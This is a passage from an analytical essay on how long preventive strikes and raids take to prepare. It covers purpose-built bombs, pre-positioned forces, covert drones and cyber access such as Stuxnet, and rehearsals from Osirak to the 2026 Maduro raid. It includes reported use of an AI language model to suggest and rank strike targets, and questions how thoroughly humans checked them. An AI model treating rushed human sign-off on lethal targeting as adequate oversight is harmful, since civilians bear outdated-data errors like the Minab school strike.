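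The Air Force gave the official go-ahead on 14 February. Laboratory workers filled the first bombs by hand, with the casings standing upright and partly buried in the ground. In a test drop the bomb went more than 100 feet into the earth, and in a rocket sled test on 26 February it broke through more than 20 feet of concrete. The next day two bombs reached the Gulf, and that night F-111 aircraft dropped them on a bunker complex at al-Taji, north of Baghdad. One missed and the other appeared to penetrate. A ceasefire took effect within hours.

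The new weapon, the GBU-28, took about five weeks from the request for ideas to its first use, and 13 days from the go-ahead. A purpose-built weapon therefore need not take years. One that took as long as the GBU-57 would not be ready during a crisis, but the GBU-28 suggests that a state without a suitable bomb can sometimes build one in time to attack a deep bunker.

The 1991 project was much faster partly because engineers had already done a lot of the preparation for other purposes. They had the barrels, the explosive, the guidance system, an aircraft that could carry the bomb, and a decade of experience with smaller penetrating bombs. The GBU-28 also weighed only about 4,700 pounds, less than a sixth of the GBU-57, and did not need to reach rooms under a mountain.

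The Air Force could also accept more risk because it controlled the sky over Iraq and could send the aircraft back if the bombs failed. One of the first two GBU-28s missed. A preventive strike often depends on surprise, and a failed first attempt warns the target, so planners would want more certainty before they started. Two bombs and a handful of tests would have been a reckless basis for attacking Fordow in June 2025. The GBU-28 is strong evidence that a weapon can be ready quickly when the war has already begun and a miss matters little, but it is weaker evidence that one can be ready quickly for a first strike.

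### Al-Kibar

At al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria, the hard part was learning what the building was for. American intelligence had noticed it by 2005 but was unsure of its purpose. In March 2007 Israeli agents obtained photographs taken inside the building, reportedly from the computer of a senior Syrian nuclear official visiting Vienna. Israeli and American analysts judged that the photographs showed a reactor much like the one that had produced plutonium for North Korea's bombs. About six months later, on the night of 5–6 September, Israel destroyed the building.

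Israel probably needed less than six months to prepare. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor, and in July Bush declined, preferring diplomacy. Israeli ministers also disagreed about the timing. According to published accounts, the security cabinet authorised the attack on 5 September and left the date to Olmert and two other ministers, who chose that night. By that count, execution took hours, and most of the six months was decision time, which the air force could use to prepare.

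The reactor stood above ground in an ordinary-looking building, so F-15 and F-16 fighters could destroy it with conventional bombs, and Israel did not need a special bomb. Studying the target still mattered, because without the photographs Israel might have bombed a building whose purpose nobody could prove, or left it alone until the reactor was running.

The reactor would soon start, which created a deadline. Once Syria had fueled and started it, bombing it could spread radioactive material near the Euphrates, so the estimate of civilian harm would have risen even though the building and the bombs were the same. A preventive strike may therefore be easier early than late, and the best time for it may come before the intelligence is complete.

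Syria denied that it had been building a reactor. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely one, and Israel publicly acknowledged the attack in 2018. Because the strike destroyed the main evidence and Syria then cleared the site, outsiders must still rely heavily on the photographs and the governments that released them.

### Faster target selection in 2026

In its 2026 campaign against Iran, the United States tried to speed up a different step, selecting large numbers of targets. By the Pentagon's count, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In March the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said his forces were using a range of AI tools to sift large amounts of data. He said the tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or even days, and that people still made the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

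The Washington Post reported that one of these tools was the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. It included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to the newspaper's sources, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published data that would let outsiders check how much time this saved or how many suggestions were wrong.

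Cooper's claim should also be read alongside Caine's account of long planning against the same targets. AI did not need to create a target list in a day if one already existed. The software may have helped to update and prioritise the list, or to find new targets once Iranian launchers and commanders started moving. That would raise the number of attacks per day but do little to shorten the execution time.

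How closely people checked the targets is also in dispute. A single reviewer going through 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. Reviewers must have had longer than that, since many people shared the work and much of it was done before the war. But Cooper's assurance that people decide does not cover how long they spent on each target, or whether they examined the evidence itself or only the software's summary of it.

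The worst known error of the campaign came on the first day, when a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Iranian officials said more than 150 people died, most of them children. In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry had found US forces responsible. The building had once been part of the base, and the targeting data was years out of date. Members of Congress asked whether AI had played a role. Unnamed officials blamed people and old records, and no public evidence shows that AI chose the school.

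If those reports are right, the failure came in the revision step, as it did in Belgrade in 1999. Faster software does not by itself correct an outdated database entry, and it may leave people less time to notice the error before a strike. But software that compares new satellite images with old records might catch such errors sooner than a busy staff could. A military that uses the time it saves to check targets more carefully could be both faster and safer, while one that uses it only to strike more targets will probably make more mistakes.

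AI could also help with a site like Fordow, for example by searching years of images for changes or running more simulations of an explosion. It would help less with details of the mountain's interior that no sensor has recorded. Engineers would still want to drop full-sized bombs on test targets before a president relied on the weapon.

### When the special weapon sets the pace

A special weapon sets the pace when no existing weapon can do the required damage and the new one takes longer than everything else that has to happen meanwhile. In the imaginary strike, suppose that the target study is complete but the forces have not moved. Moving them takes 14 days, rehearsal 10 and the flight 1. The time from order to impact is then

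max(time to build the weapon, 14) + 10 + 1 days.

The GBU-28 took 13 days after its official go-ahead, and a weapon built that quickly would add nothing to the total of 25 days. Counted from the request for ideas, it took five weeks, which raises the total to 46 days. The GBU-57 project had already run for five years when DTRA's first officer began work on Fordow, and a weapon that takes that long accounts for almost all of the wait.

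Planners can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a different part of the target. Even a deeply buried plant usually needs entrances, air and electricity, and some of these are at the surface. In June 2025 Israel, which had neither the GBU-57 nor an aircraft to carry it, wrecked the power supply at Natanz with ordinary weapons. But an enemy can often restore a cable or clear an entrance much faster than it can replace a hall full of centrifuges. Such a strike may be enough for a leader who needs a delay of a few weeks, but probably not for one who wants to stop a programme for years.

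Ordinary weapons were enough at al-Kibar because the reactor was above ground and Israel attacked before it began operating. They would also be enough against most unprotected buildings, however valuable the contents. For such targets, the slow part is finding out what the building does, which part matters and who else is inside. Israel did not yet have the photographs in 2006, so a stock of special bombs would not have helped it then.

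## Forces, agents and computer access placed in advance

Pre-positioning means placing forces, weapons, agents or computer access within reach of a target before the order to strike. Planning cannot replace it, because a ship in another ocean still has to sail within range, even if the staff knows exactly which ships the attack needs and the right bombs are in store. At 20 knots, a typical speed for a long passage, a warship covers 480 nautical miles a day, so a voyage of 4,000 nautical miles takes more than eight days.

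Aircraft are much faster, but most cannot fight for long without a base nearby. Fighters need tankers to reach a distant region, and once there they need fuel, bombs, spare parts and mechanics. Long-range bombers are the main exception, which is why B-2s could attack Fordow in June 2025 from a base in Missouri.

A military can also place only its heavy equipment in advance. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the US Marine Corps already had ships loaded with equipment at Diego Garcia, an island in the Indian Ocean. Marines flew to Saudi Arabia and met the first of those ships about a week after the president's order. The Army's heavy divisions, whose tanks were in the United States, took much longer to arrive.

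### Iran, January 2026

In January 2026 Iran's government was killing protesters, and Trump had promised to help them. According to Axios' *Two months, two tracks* (2026), he was about to order strikes on 14 January but pulled back. His advisers had already shown him several ways to attack. His reasons for pulling back included word that Iran had cancelled 800 executions, pressure from Arab governments and doubt that a strike would bring down the regime, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *In Iran crisis, Trump confronted limits of U.S. military power* (2026), which carried the Washington Post's reporting.

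Another reason for delay was a shortage of forces. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* had gone to the Caribbean in October, and Pentagon officials worried that too little firepower remained in the Middle East to repel an Iranian counterattack. Netanyahu asked Trump to hold off because Israel was not fully prepared to defend itself.

The Pentagon's main shortage was in defence. The United States could already have launched a punitive strike but could not fully protect its allies from the response, according to *U.S. Military in the Middle East* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS. A month later, Toropin and Finley's *US military assembles largest force of warships, aircraft in Middle East* (2026) quoted Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution making a similar point, that B-2s would be enough if the United States wanted only to hit what was left of Iran's nuclear programme. A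 state that expects retaliation has to put its defences in place first, which can take weeks, while the bombers need less than a day.

The carrier *Abraham Lincoln* received orders for the Middle East on about 15 January. It was still in the South China Sea the next day and had arrived by 26 January (Toropin, 2026). By then the Iranian government had crushed the demonstrations. Distance was only one cause of the missed opportunity, since Trump might have held back even with a carrier in the Gulf.

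### The build-up and the order of February 2026

By late January Trump had turned to demanding that Iran give up its nuclear ambitions, and the build-up continued during the talks. The *Ford* received its orders on 12 February and entered the Mediterranean on 20 February, Agence France-Presse (2026) reported. On 19 February, officials said the strike force was waiting for the ship, according to a report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The *Ford* left a naval base in Crete on 26 February, two days before the attack.

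The aircraft arrived faster. The Military Air Tracking Alliance, a group of about 30 volunteers and researchers, tracked the flights using open sources. By 20 February it had counted more than 85 tankers and 170 cargo planes heading for the Middle East and Europe (Toropin and Finley, 2026, *Here's what we know about the buildup of U.S. military assets*). Within about a week the count had passed 100 tankers and 200 cargo planes, along with more than 100 fighters. Satellite photos showed over 50 aircraft at one Jordanian base. The cargo planes carried vehicles, support equipment and munitions for the squadrons, so their number gives a rough idea of how much support fighters need.

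The length of the build-up depends on where the count starts. At a Pentagon briefing on 2 March, General Caine put it at 30 days, which leaves out the *Lincoln*'s voyage. About 44 days passed between the carrier's orders and the first strikes. Hegseth said at the same briefing that the military had discreetly brought in defensive equipment before the 30-day build-up began.

Intelligence about a leadership meeting in Tehran determined the date of the attack. On 23 February, Netanyahu told Trump that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his top advisers would meet in one place that Saturday, according to Axios' *The Trump-Netanyahu call that changed the Middle East* (2026). The original plan had been to strike in late March or early April. New intelligence suggested that the meeting had moved from Saturday night to Saturday morning, according to Reuters reporting in Air Force Times' *Trump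 approved Iran operation after Netanyahu argued for joint killing of Khamenei*.

At 12:25 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, Trump told reporters that he had not made a final decision. According to Associated Press' *From doubts about nuke talks to an Air Force One flight* (2026), he gave the order at 3:38 p.m. aboard Air Force One. The message read in part, "No aborts. Good luck." The operation began at 1:15 on Saturday morning, which was 9:45 in Tehran. According to Reuters' *Factbox-Top U.S. general outlines initial timeline of U.S. military operation in Iran* (2026), an Israeli strike on Khamenei's compound killed him and triggered the American attack, which began with Tomahawk missiles fired from Navy ships.

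That gives an execution time of about nine and a half hours. The figure is approximate because Caine's 1:15 is the official start of the operation, not a recorded impact, and Axios wrote that bombs fell on Tehran eleven hours after the order. It also doesn't measure how fast the forces could have moved, because they were waiting for a meeting and a later order might have worked too.

Some of the force may have left before the order. Caine included bombers from the United States in the opening wave, and to reach Iran by 1:15, a B-2 would have had to take off almost nine hours before Trump gave the final order. But Caine also said that wave launched at 1:15, so the B-2s may have arrived much later in the day.

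Because its forces were already in place, the United States could act on the intelligence. Netanyahu's call came five days before the meeting, and the *Lincoln* had needed up to 11 days to arrive. If the carriers had still been in the South China Sea and the Caribbean, the United States would have had to attack without them or let the meeting pass. A buried plant will still be there in a month, so pre-positioning matters less for fixed targets unless a deadline is near, as it was at al-Kibar.

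The build-up was also incomplete when the attack began. On 24 February CSIS judged that the force was too small for a multi-week air campaign and that an attack on Iran's leaders was unlikely. Four days later the campaign opened with the killing of Khamenei, and on 2 March Caine said more forces were still arriving. The United States needed only enough forces in place to start the campaign and survive the first response.

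### Operation Rising Lion

Iran could watch American carriers approach in 2026. In June 2025 it apparently failed to detect the weapons Israel had placed on Iranian soil, although Iranian officials knew that Israel might attack. Israel's attack, Operation Rising Lion, began just after midnight on 13 June.

Israel's attack on Iran began with small explosive drones that Israeli commandos had reportedly placed inside the country months earlier. According to CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots*, the drones hit air defence radars and communications sites and drew attention toward Tehran's western approaches. Minutes later, more than 200 Israeli aircraft attacked over 100 targets, including nuclear sites, missile bases and the homes or headquarters of senior commanders.

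An Israeli security source described three preparations in Ynetnews' *Mossad planted kamikaze drone base near Iranian capital, major covert strike reveals*. Units of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had left guided weapons in open ground near surface-to-air missile batteries, and operators fired them remotely when the air campaign began. Other weapons, hidden in vehicles that agents had smuggled into Iran, attacked air defences to clear a path for the jets. From a base near Tehran, agents launched explosive drones at launchers for ballistic missiles that could reach Israel.

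These weapons saved time mainly by shortening the work that had to come before the main bombing. The flight takes a jet only about two hours. An air force facing intact defences normally attacks them from long range first, and sends most of its aircraft closer only once it is safe. *Operation Rising Lion* (2025), an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, noted that on the first night some Israeli aircraft carried bombs that they had to release fairly close to their targets, and took this as a sign that Israel had control of the air early on.

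The smuggled weapons account for only part of Israel's success. Israel's raids in October 2024 had already damaged Iranian air defences, and F-35 stealth fighters presumably attacked more of them in the first wave. Nobody has published a breakdown of which weapons destroyed which targets. The attack on the missile launchers also had limited effect, since Iran had still fired nearly 300 ballistic missiles by 15 June.

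A former Israeli intelligence officer said that the Mossad and the military had worked together for at least three years to lay the groundwork for the June 2025 attack, according to Associated Press' *How Israel used spies, smuggled drones and AI*. If so, the work began more than two years before Netanyahu approved the attack plan in November 2024. If Israel had started recruiting agents only after that approval, it would probably not have been ready by June.

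Delay increases the risk that weapons hidden in enemy territory will be found. Israel nearly attacked in April and again in May. If the drones were already inside Iran, as CSIS's account suggests, each postponement gave the Iranian police more time to find them. American carriers don't need to hide and can wait in plain view for a month, although waiting prolongs deployments. The *Ford* had been on extended deployment since June 2025, according to DW.

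Most of this account comes from Israel. The Associated Press spoke to 10 current and former Israeli officials, some of them anonymous, and could not independently verify some of their claims. Sima Shine, a former head of research at the Mossad, confirmed the outline on the record, but she too was an Israeli insider. Israel had good reason to publicize the operation, because a government that believes spies are everywhere may waste much effort looking for them. RUSI called the claim that agents had built drones inside Iran an allegation.

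Some accounts went beyond the evidence. In *How Israel's Operation Rising Lion Dismantled Iran from Within*, a report for the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, Riboua stated that Israel did not rely on cross-border operations, but some 200 aircraft crossed the border. Riboua also called the nuclear talks due in Oman that weekend fictitious, but Associated Press reported that Iran and the United States had planned a sixth round there.

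The best corroboration comes from Iran, whose police chief, Ahmadreza Radan, said on state television that the authorities had found several vehicles carrying small drones. He accused "traitors" of using drones to distract the air defences. Iranian officials may have preferred blaming traitors to blaming their own radar crews, but they had little reason to invent an Israeli success. It is therefore fairly safe to believe that Israel had armed drones inside Iran and used them against air defences. The three-year figure and the share of the damage the drones caused are much less certain.

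### Access to computer networks

A state can also gain access to an enemy's computers before a war and use it to interrupt communications or damage equipment when the war begins. Caine said US Cyber Command and US Space Command were the "first movers" in February 2026 and disrupted Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond. He did not explain how. Jamming a radio link doesn't require access to a computer, but disabling a network from within does, and nobody can be sure of gaining that access in the nine hours after an order.

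Stuxnet, the best-documented example, shows how long this kind of preparation can take. It was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz. The Associated Press says it is believed to be an Israeli and American creation, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. In 2012 the journalist David Sanger reported in the New York Times that the programme began in 2006 under President George W. Bush. The security company Symantec found that the software's creators had registered internet addresses for it in November 2005, and that an early version was in circulation two years later.

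The work resembled target development for a bomb. By Sanger's account, it began with a program that mapped how Natanz's computers ran the plant and reported back. American engineers then built replicas of part of the plant with centrifuges that Libya had handed over when it gave up its nuclear programme. They tested the attack software on these machines until it wrecked one. The control computers at Natanz had no internet connection, so people had to carry the software inside, knowingly or not.

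Most of the known damage from Stuxnet came in late 2009 and early 2010, when Iran took about 1,000 centrifuges out of service, some four years after the earliest trace of the software that Symantec found. Iran replaced the machines fairly quickly, and analysts still disagree about whether Stuxnet delayed its programme much. In June 2010 a security company in Belarus discovered the software, which had spread to computers far from Natanz. Software makers then repaired the flaws it relied on, and Iran cleaned its systems.

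Unlike Stuxnet, which was peacetime sabotage, Nitro Zeus was a reported American plan for a war with Iran. In February 2016 Sanger and Mark Mazzetti wrote in the New York Times that it would have disabled Iran's air defences, communications and important parts of its power grid. They drew on interviews with people involved and on research for the documentary film *Zero Days*. The project reportedly included placing software in Iranian networks in advance, and at its height involved thousands of American military and intelligence personnel and tens of millions of dollars. The United States shelved it after the nuclear agreement of July 2015. No government has confirmed the details, so the reporting is stronger evidence of what officials wanted to be able to do than of whether the plan would have worked.

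In March 2011, when the United States was about to attack Libya's air defences, the Obama administration considered a cyberattack without such groundwork, but used missiles and aircraft instead. The New York Times reported that October that officials worried about setting a precedent and doubted that they could prepare the cyberattack at such short notice.

An attacker has to gain computer access early because each step depends on the one before. The attacker must find a way into a network and then learn which of its computers matter, often without help from anyone who works there. Software that damages equipment usually has to fit that equipment closely, so engineers need to know the exact model and want to test on a copy. More money may help with the testing, but it cannot guarantee access by a given date. All of this is harder in a crisis, because a country that expects an attack will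 watch its networks more closely.

Access can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the attacker, such as the owner updating the software, replacing a computer or changing who can log in. Sometimes the owner finds the intruder and leaves the connection open to watch. The attacker can test whether access still works by using it, but the owner might notice each test. With an isolated network like the one at Natanz, there may be no connection to test. Even so, American agencies have said that Chinese state hackers stayed inside some US infrastructure networks for at least five years.

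### Lead time, upkeep and discovery

The table compares the three kinds of pre-positioning. The lead times come from the cases above, and the other entries are judgments.

| | Lead time | Upkeep | Risk of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible forces | Days for aircraft, one to several weeks for ships and supplies | High, and the forces are unavailable elsewhere | Almost certain, often within days |
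| Covert agents and weapons | Months to place weapons, years to build the network | Modest in money, but agents risk their lives | Low on any one day, growing with time |
| Network access | Months to years | Skilled staff who keep checking and repairing it | Uncertain, and the attacker may not know that it has happened |

A small risk of discovery adds up when a state keeps its preparations in place for years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other side has a 2 percent chance each month of finding a hidden weapon. The chance that the weapon stays hidden for six months is

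0.98⁶ ≈ 89 percent,

and for three years it is

0.98³⁶ ≈ 48 percent.

The real risk is probably less regular. One arrest could expose several hiding places at once, and a search after a crisis may find what years of routine policing missed.

States can reduce this risk by doing the slow work early and delaying the incriminating work. Recruiting drivers and renting buildings takes years, but agents are harder to catch if they aren't yet storing weapons. Israel may have done something like this, since accounts describe years of groundwork and drones that arrived only months before the attack. Similarly, a state can keep its access to a computer network for years and add destructive software only when a conflict seems likely. But some work then remains to be done between the decision and the strike.

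Hidden preparations are also harder to inspect than tankers on a runway, whose crews can report whether the aircraft can fly. Planners cannot easily check whether a drone stored all winter in an Iranian shed still works, or whether a program still runs on a computer that cannot send messages out. If they rely on either, they need a backup. In June 2025, Israel's F-35s could have attacked the radars if the drones had failed, though probably at greater risk to the pilots.

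## Rehearsals

In a general exercise, units practise a kind of fighting, such as long-range bombing at night, without a particular target in mind. In a mission rehearsal, they practise one planned operation, with the crews, distances and sequence in the plan. Some militaries also rehearse on a replica of the target, such as a tabletop model or a full-size copy of a building. A general exercise can also serve as a message to an adversary, but planners normally try to keep a mission rehearsal secret.

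Rehearsing a plan exposes faults missed on paper and shows how long each step actually takes. Units that seldom work together learn each other's signals and habits. Rehearsal also helps commanders estimate the chance of success, and a leader who trusts that estimate may decide sooner. Rehearsal can therefore shorten decision time as well as execution time.

In the imaginary strike on a hardened site, the rehearsal took 10 days and could not start until the weapon was finished and the forces were in place. A replica loosens the second condition, because crews can practise at home while ships and supplies move. If the study and the weapon are ready, the total becomes

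max(14, 10) + 1 = 15 days

instead of 25, which leaves the crews four days to join the rest of the force.

Osirak is the only preventive strike among the cases below. The others are raids to rescue or capture people, and more is publicly known about how the raiders practised. Soldiers who have to land in the dark and search a building probably gain more from rehearsal than bomber crews do, so rehearsal may add less to an air strike than it did to these raids.

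### Osirak

Israel began tentative planning against the Iraqi reactor in 1978, and in October 1980 Prime Minister Menachem Begin's cabinet secretly decided to attack it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* (2012). The raid was first set for 17 May 1981, about seven months after the decision.

The target was more than 600 miles away, farther than the Israeli air force had ever flown for an attack. Its new F-16s could not refuel on the way and carried barely enough fuel to get back. Israel Hayom (2021) reported that the pilots practised long flights at low level and that commanders told them the target only after months of training, though it was apparently easy to guess.

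Planners chose ordinary unguided bombs to keep the mission simple. They calculated that eight direct hits would destroy the reactor, and that 16 well-aimed bombs gave a 99 percent chance of doing so. Unguided bombs required accurate flying, but Israel did not have to wait for a special weapon.

On 7 June, 14 of the 16 bombs hit. Both misses came from Iftach Spector, a celebrated fighter pilot and squadron commander who had joined late and had not done the full training. This is weak evidence for the value of rehearsal because it involves a single pilot. If one of the eight pilots was going to miss for reasons unrelated to training, there was a one in eight chance that it would be Spector.

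The training also helped when something went wrong. The mission leader, Zeev Raz, was looking for a lake island that marked the start of the bombing run. Rain had flooded the island, so he began his dive late and had to circle back. His wingman bombed first, the others followed, and the whole attack took 80 seconds.

The force was presumably ready by 17 May. Begin postponed the raid because the opposition leader, Shimon Peres, hoped that France's next president would make the reactor harmless. The last three weeks before the raid were therefore spent on the decision to strike. The aircraft dropped their first bomb about 100 minutes after take-off.

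### Son Tay

In May 1970 American analysts spotted signs of prisoners of war in a compound at Son Tay, about 30 miles west of Hanoi. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved the idea of a rescue on 10 July, and training began in Florida in August, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Into Son Tay* (2018).

The CIA built a tabletop model that let the raiders study the camp from any angle and under different phases of the moon. The raiders practised the assault on a full-size mock-up made of wooden posts and cloth. According to Callie Oettinger, writing for The History Reader, they practised different parts of the rescue 170 times.

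The raiding force was ready for a period of suitable moonlight in late October, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ruled out those dates because of diplomacy with China. The raiders flew to Thailand between 10 and 14 November. President Nixon's formal approval arrived on 18 November, and helicopters landed at the camp between two and three days later, at about 2:19 a.m. on 21 November. The mission commander had brought the raid forward by a day to avoid a typhoon.

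The raid closely matched the rehearsals. The Americans spent 29 minutes on the ground, against a planned 30, and none of them died. One helicopter landed at the wrong compound, 400 metres away, and its soldiers fought more than 100 enemy troops there before flying on to the prison. The men already at the prison had practised for the loss of any one helicopter, and they used the version of the plan that did not need the missing group.

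But there were no prisoners in the camp. North Vietnam had moved them in July, in what one of them described as a routine transfer. The rehearsals had not yet begun, so shorter ones would not have helped. To find the prisoners there, the United States would have had to raid the camp within about two months of noticing it, when the country had neither a trained force nor a plan.

The American government had reason to suspect the camp was empty. On 20 November the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs two piles of evidence of about equal size, one suggesting that the prisoners had gone and the other that they were still there. Suppose, for illustration, that this meant even odds, and that the rehearsals justified 95 percent confidence in the assault. The chance of bringing anyone home was then

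0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 48 percent.

A perfect assault would have raised the chance of success only to 50 percent. By November, another month of practice would have added almost nothing, while one reliable report from inside the camp might have led planners to call off the raid.

Mark Amidon, an Air Force officer who studied the raid, blamed groupthink at the Pentagon, and John Gargus, the raid's lead navigator, agreed with him. Months of successful practice may have made the raid harder to call off. Cancelling was not clearly the right choice, since an even chance of freeing dozens of men might be worth the risk. But it would have been a mistake to treat confidence in the assault as a substitute for confidence in the intelligence.

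### The hostage mission of 1980

On 4 November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Over the next five and a half months an American task force prepared a rescue. Eight helicopters were to fly from the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* to Desert One, a site in the Iranian desert, where transport aircraft would meet them with fuel and the assault troops. The helicopters would then carry the troops to a hiding place near Tehran.

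Six senior officers under a retired admiral, James Holloway, wrote the official review, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980). One of them, Leroy Manor, had commanded the Son Tay raid, which may have inclined him to value rehearsal.

The first joint exercise, on 18 and 19 December, went badly because the helicopter crews had trouble navigating at night. The task force replaced nine pilots and fitted better navigation equipment. Later exercises in January, February and March went progressively better. By 28 March the force could have carried out the mission at seven days' notice.

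President Carter approved the plan on the evening of 16 April, after commanders had briefed him, and the helicopters took off on 24 April. Those eight days match the stated readiness well, although the commander had chosen the date partly for its moonlight. Commanders could not wait much longer because the nights were getting shorter. The helicopters needed nine hours of darkness, including one in reserve, and by 1 May there would be only nine hours and 16 minutes.

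Two hours into the flight, one crew abandoned its helicopter after a warning of rotor blade failure. The rest then flew into clouds of suspended dust. A second helicopter lost important instruments and turned back, and a third reached Desert One with a broken hydraulic pump. That left five working helicopters, one fewer than the minimum for continuing, and the task force commander called off the mission with Carter's agreement. As the aircraft prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a transport plane full of fuel, and eight men died.

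Each part of the force had practised its role, but the whole force had never rehearsed the final plan. Commanders did not settle on Desert One until after the last major exercise, though they had done so by 7 April. In mid-April they checked the refuelling method with one tanker and four helicopters, half as many helicopters as were due to use the site. Helicopter and transport crews did not always meet after exercises to discuss what had gone wrong, and some transport crews flew home and sent in their comments instead.

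The review group concluded that a full-dress rehearsal would have improved readiness and probably exposed weaknesses in command. For example, the commander of the second helicopter later said that he would have gone on if he had known the air was clear at Desert One. He was minutes from the end of the dust, but nobody told him because the crews were keeping radio silence. A rehearsal in which one helicopter lost contact with the others might have led commanders to ask what its crew should do.

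One more working helicopter would have allowed the mission to continue, but the helicopters were already up to 85 minutes late, so continuing might have ended worse. A rehearsal in Arizona or Nevada might not have encountered dust either, and it could not have fixed the pump. The group unanimously found that no single action or omission had caused the failure, and that none of its proposed changes could have guaranteed success.

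Rehearsal might have helped more with the decision to send only eight helicopters. If each helicopter has a 10 percent chance of dropping out and failures are independent, the chance that at least six of the eight arrive in working order is about 96 percent. If the failure rate is 25 percent, that chance falls to about 68 percent. Long practice flights can help show which failure rate is more realistic. The planners had some evidence of this kind, and the group accepted that it may have made eight look reasonable at the time. But dust can affect every helicopter at once, so their failures may not be independent as the calculation assumes.

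The planners had defensible reasons for not holding joint rehearsals. The plan kept changing as intelligence arrived, and from mid-December they had to be ready to attempt some kind of rescue at short notice. Their main worry was secrecy. The review group thought that good cover stories would have allowed more joint practice, but it couldn't say at what point a leak would have become likely. Before the 1970 raid on Son Tay, a single force trained intensively in Florida for months and kept it secret, though this may not hold for other forces or times.

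Partial rehearsals may also have made commanders and planners overconfident. By 8 February they believed for the first time that they could carry out the rescue. With hindsight, the review group judged that it first had a realistic chance of success at the end of March. To preserve secrecy, the planners had also largely reviewed their own work. A leader who relies on a success estimate needs to know which parts of the plan the force has practised and whether anyone outside the planning team has checked it.

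William Odom, an officer on the White House's National Security Council staff, interpreted the findings more harshly. In *Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff*, he wrote that the evidence led to "devastating conclusions" about the Joint Chiefs' ability to plan such operations.

### The capture of Maduro

In the early hours of 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, at his compound in Caracas. CIA officers had been in the country since August collecting information on him, according to The Boston Globe's *Inside ‘Operation Absolute Resolve,’ the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026), which carried New York Times reporting. The Washington Times (2026) reported that officials had built a replica of the compound in Kentucky, where soldiers of Delta Force, an elite Army unit, rehearsed repeatedly.

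General Caine said the point of rehearsing so many times was to make mistakes impossible, according to Defense One's *How ‘Absolute Resolve’ harnessed 150 aircraft and more* (2026). Other aircraft had to suppress the air defences before the helicopters arrived, so planners had to coordinate the timing of more than 150 aircraft from about 20 bases and ships.

Caine said the force was "set" in early December. It then waited about four weeks for the final order. Defense One cited an ABC News report that officials had considered Christmas Day, but that the operation was postponed while American forces bombed targets in Nigeria. Trump authorised the raid several days before it happened and left the exact timing to the military. Bad weather then delayed it. "We waited four days," Trump said, according to Fortune (2026).

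The final order came at 10:46 p.m. Washington time on 2 January, and the helicopters reached the compound two hours and 15 minutes later, at 1:01 a.m. Trump had authorised the operation several days earlier, and most of the delay was spent waiting for clouds to clear. As with the strike on Iran in June 2025, the time from final order to arrival covers only the last step.

Trump said the soldiers broke through steel doors within seconds and reached Maduro before he could shut himself in a reinforced room. If that is accurate, the raid may have succeeded because the soldiers had practised on a replica, since a minute's delay at the first door could have given Maduro time to shut himself in. But Trump was celebrating the raid when he gave this account, and the soldiers might have been just as fast without the replica.

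Weak opposition also helped. Venezuelan air defences stood in the open and were easy targets, according to CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe*, and Venezuelan commanders reacted too late. The United States had a source close to Maduro who could report his movements. Without that source, the soldiers might have stormed a house they knew well and found it empty, as happened at the Son Tay camp.

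A force's skills fade while it waits unless crews keep practising. In late February 1980, the task force held an exercise partly to maintain the skills it already had. A rehearsed force also has to keep track of its target. If Maduro had moved to another house in December, the model in Kentucky would have been much less useful.

### Entebbe

On 27 June 1976 hijackers seized an Air France airliner flying from Tel Aviv to Paris and forced it to fly to Entebbe, in Uganda, whose ruler, Idi Amin, supported them. They released most of the non-Israeli passengers and threatened to kill the remaining hostages. On the night of 3 July, Israeli commandos flew about 2,500 miles to the airport in transport aircraft and rescued 102 hostages. Three hostages and the commander of the assault unit, Yonatan Netanyahu, died in the raid. Ugandans later murdered a fourth hostage, who had been in hospital.

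Israel planned and rehearsed the operation within a week, which seems to contradict the view that fast operations need months of practice. But much of the preparation probably already existed.

The main assault unit, Sayeret Matkal, was a standing force that trained for hostage rescues. Two years earlier it had stormed a school at Ma'alot, in northern Israel, and failed to save 25 hostages. The unit and the wider army drew lessons from that failure, and the Entebbe chapter of *Spec Ops*, by the American naval officer William McRaven, begins with them, according to the Jewish Journal. An Israeli company had helped build the airport terminal and still had drawings of it. Israeli officers had served in Uganda until Amin expelled them in 1972, and hostages the hijackers had released could describe the guards and the rooms.

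The planners nevertheless spent some of their few days rehearsing. They built a rough mock-up of the terminal and ran through the whole operation on the night of 2 July. By most accounts the army's chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, had doubted the plan and backed it only after that night's practice. The cabinet approved the operation the next day, after the aircraft had taken off. So even in this case, rehearsal seems to have sped up the decision.

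The Americans had no equivalent organisation for the 1980 mission. The Holloway group found that the Joint Chiefs had to start almost from nothing, setting up a headquarters, writing a plan, choosing units and training them before any rescue was possible. The group thought that a small standing task force would have sped this up and recommended creating one. After the mission failed, the United States built permanent forces for such missions, including the Army helicopter regiment that flew to Maduro's compound.

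Standing units explain only part of the difference between one week and five months. At Entebbe the aircraft could land within a short drive of the hostages. The American hostages were in the middle of Tehran, a hostile capital that no transport plane could reach, so the rescuers needed helicopters, a refuelling stop and a second night. Even a force as practised as Sayeret Matkal would have needed longer to prepare for that.

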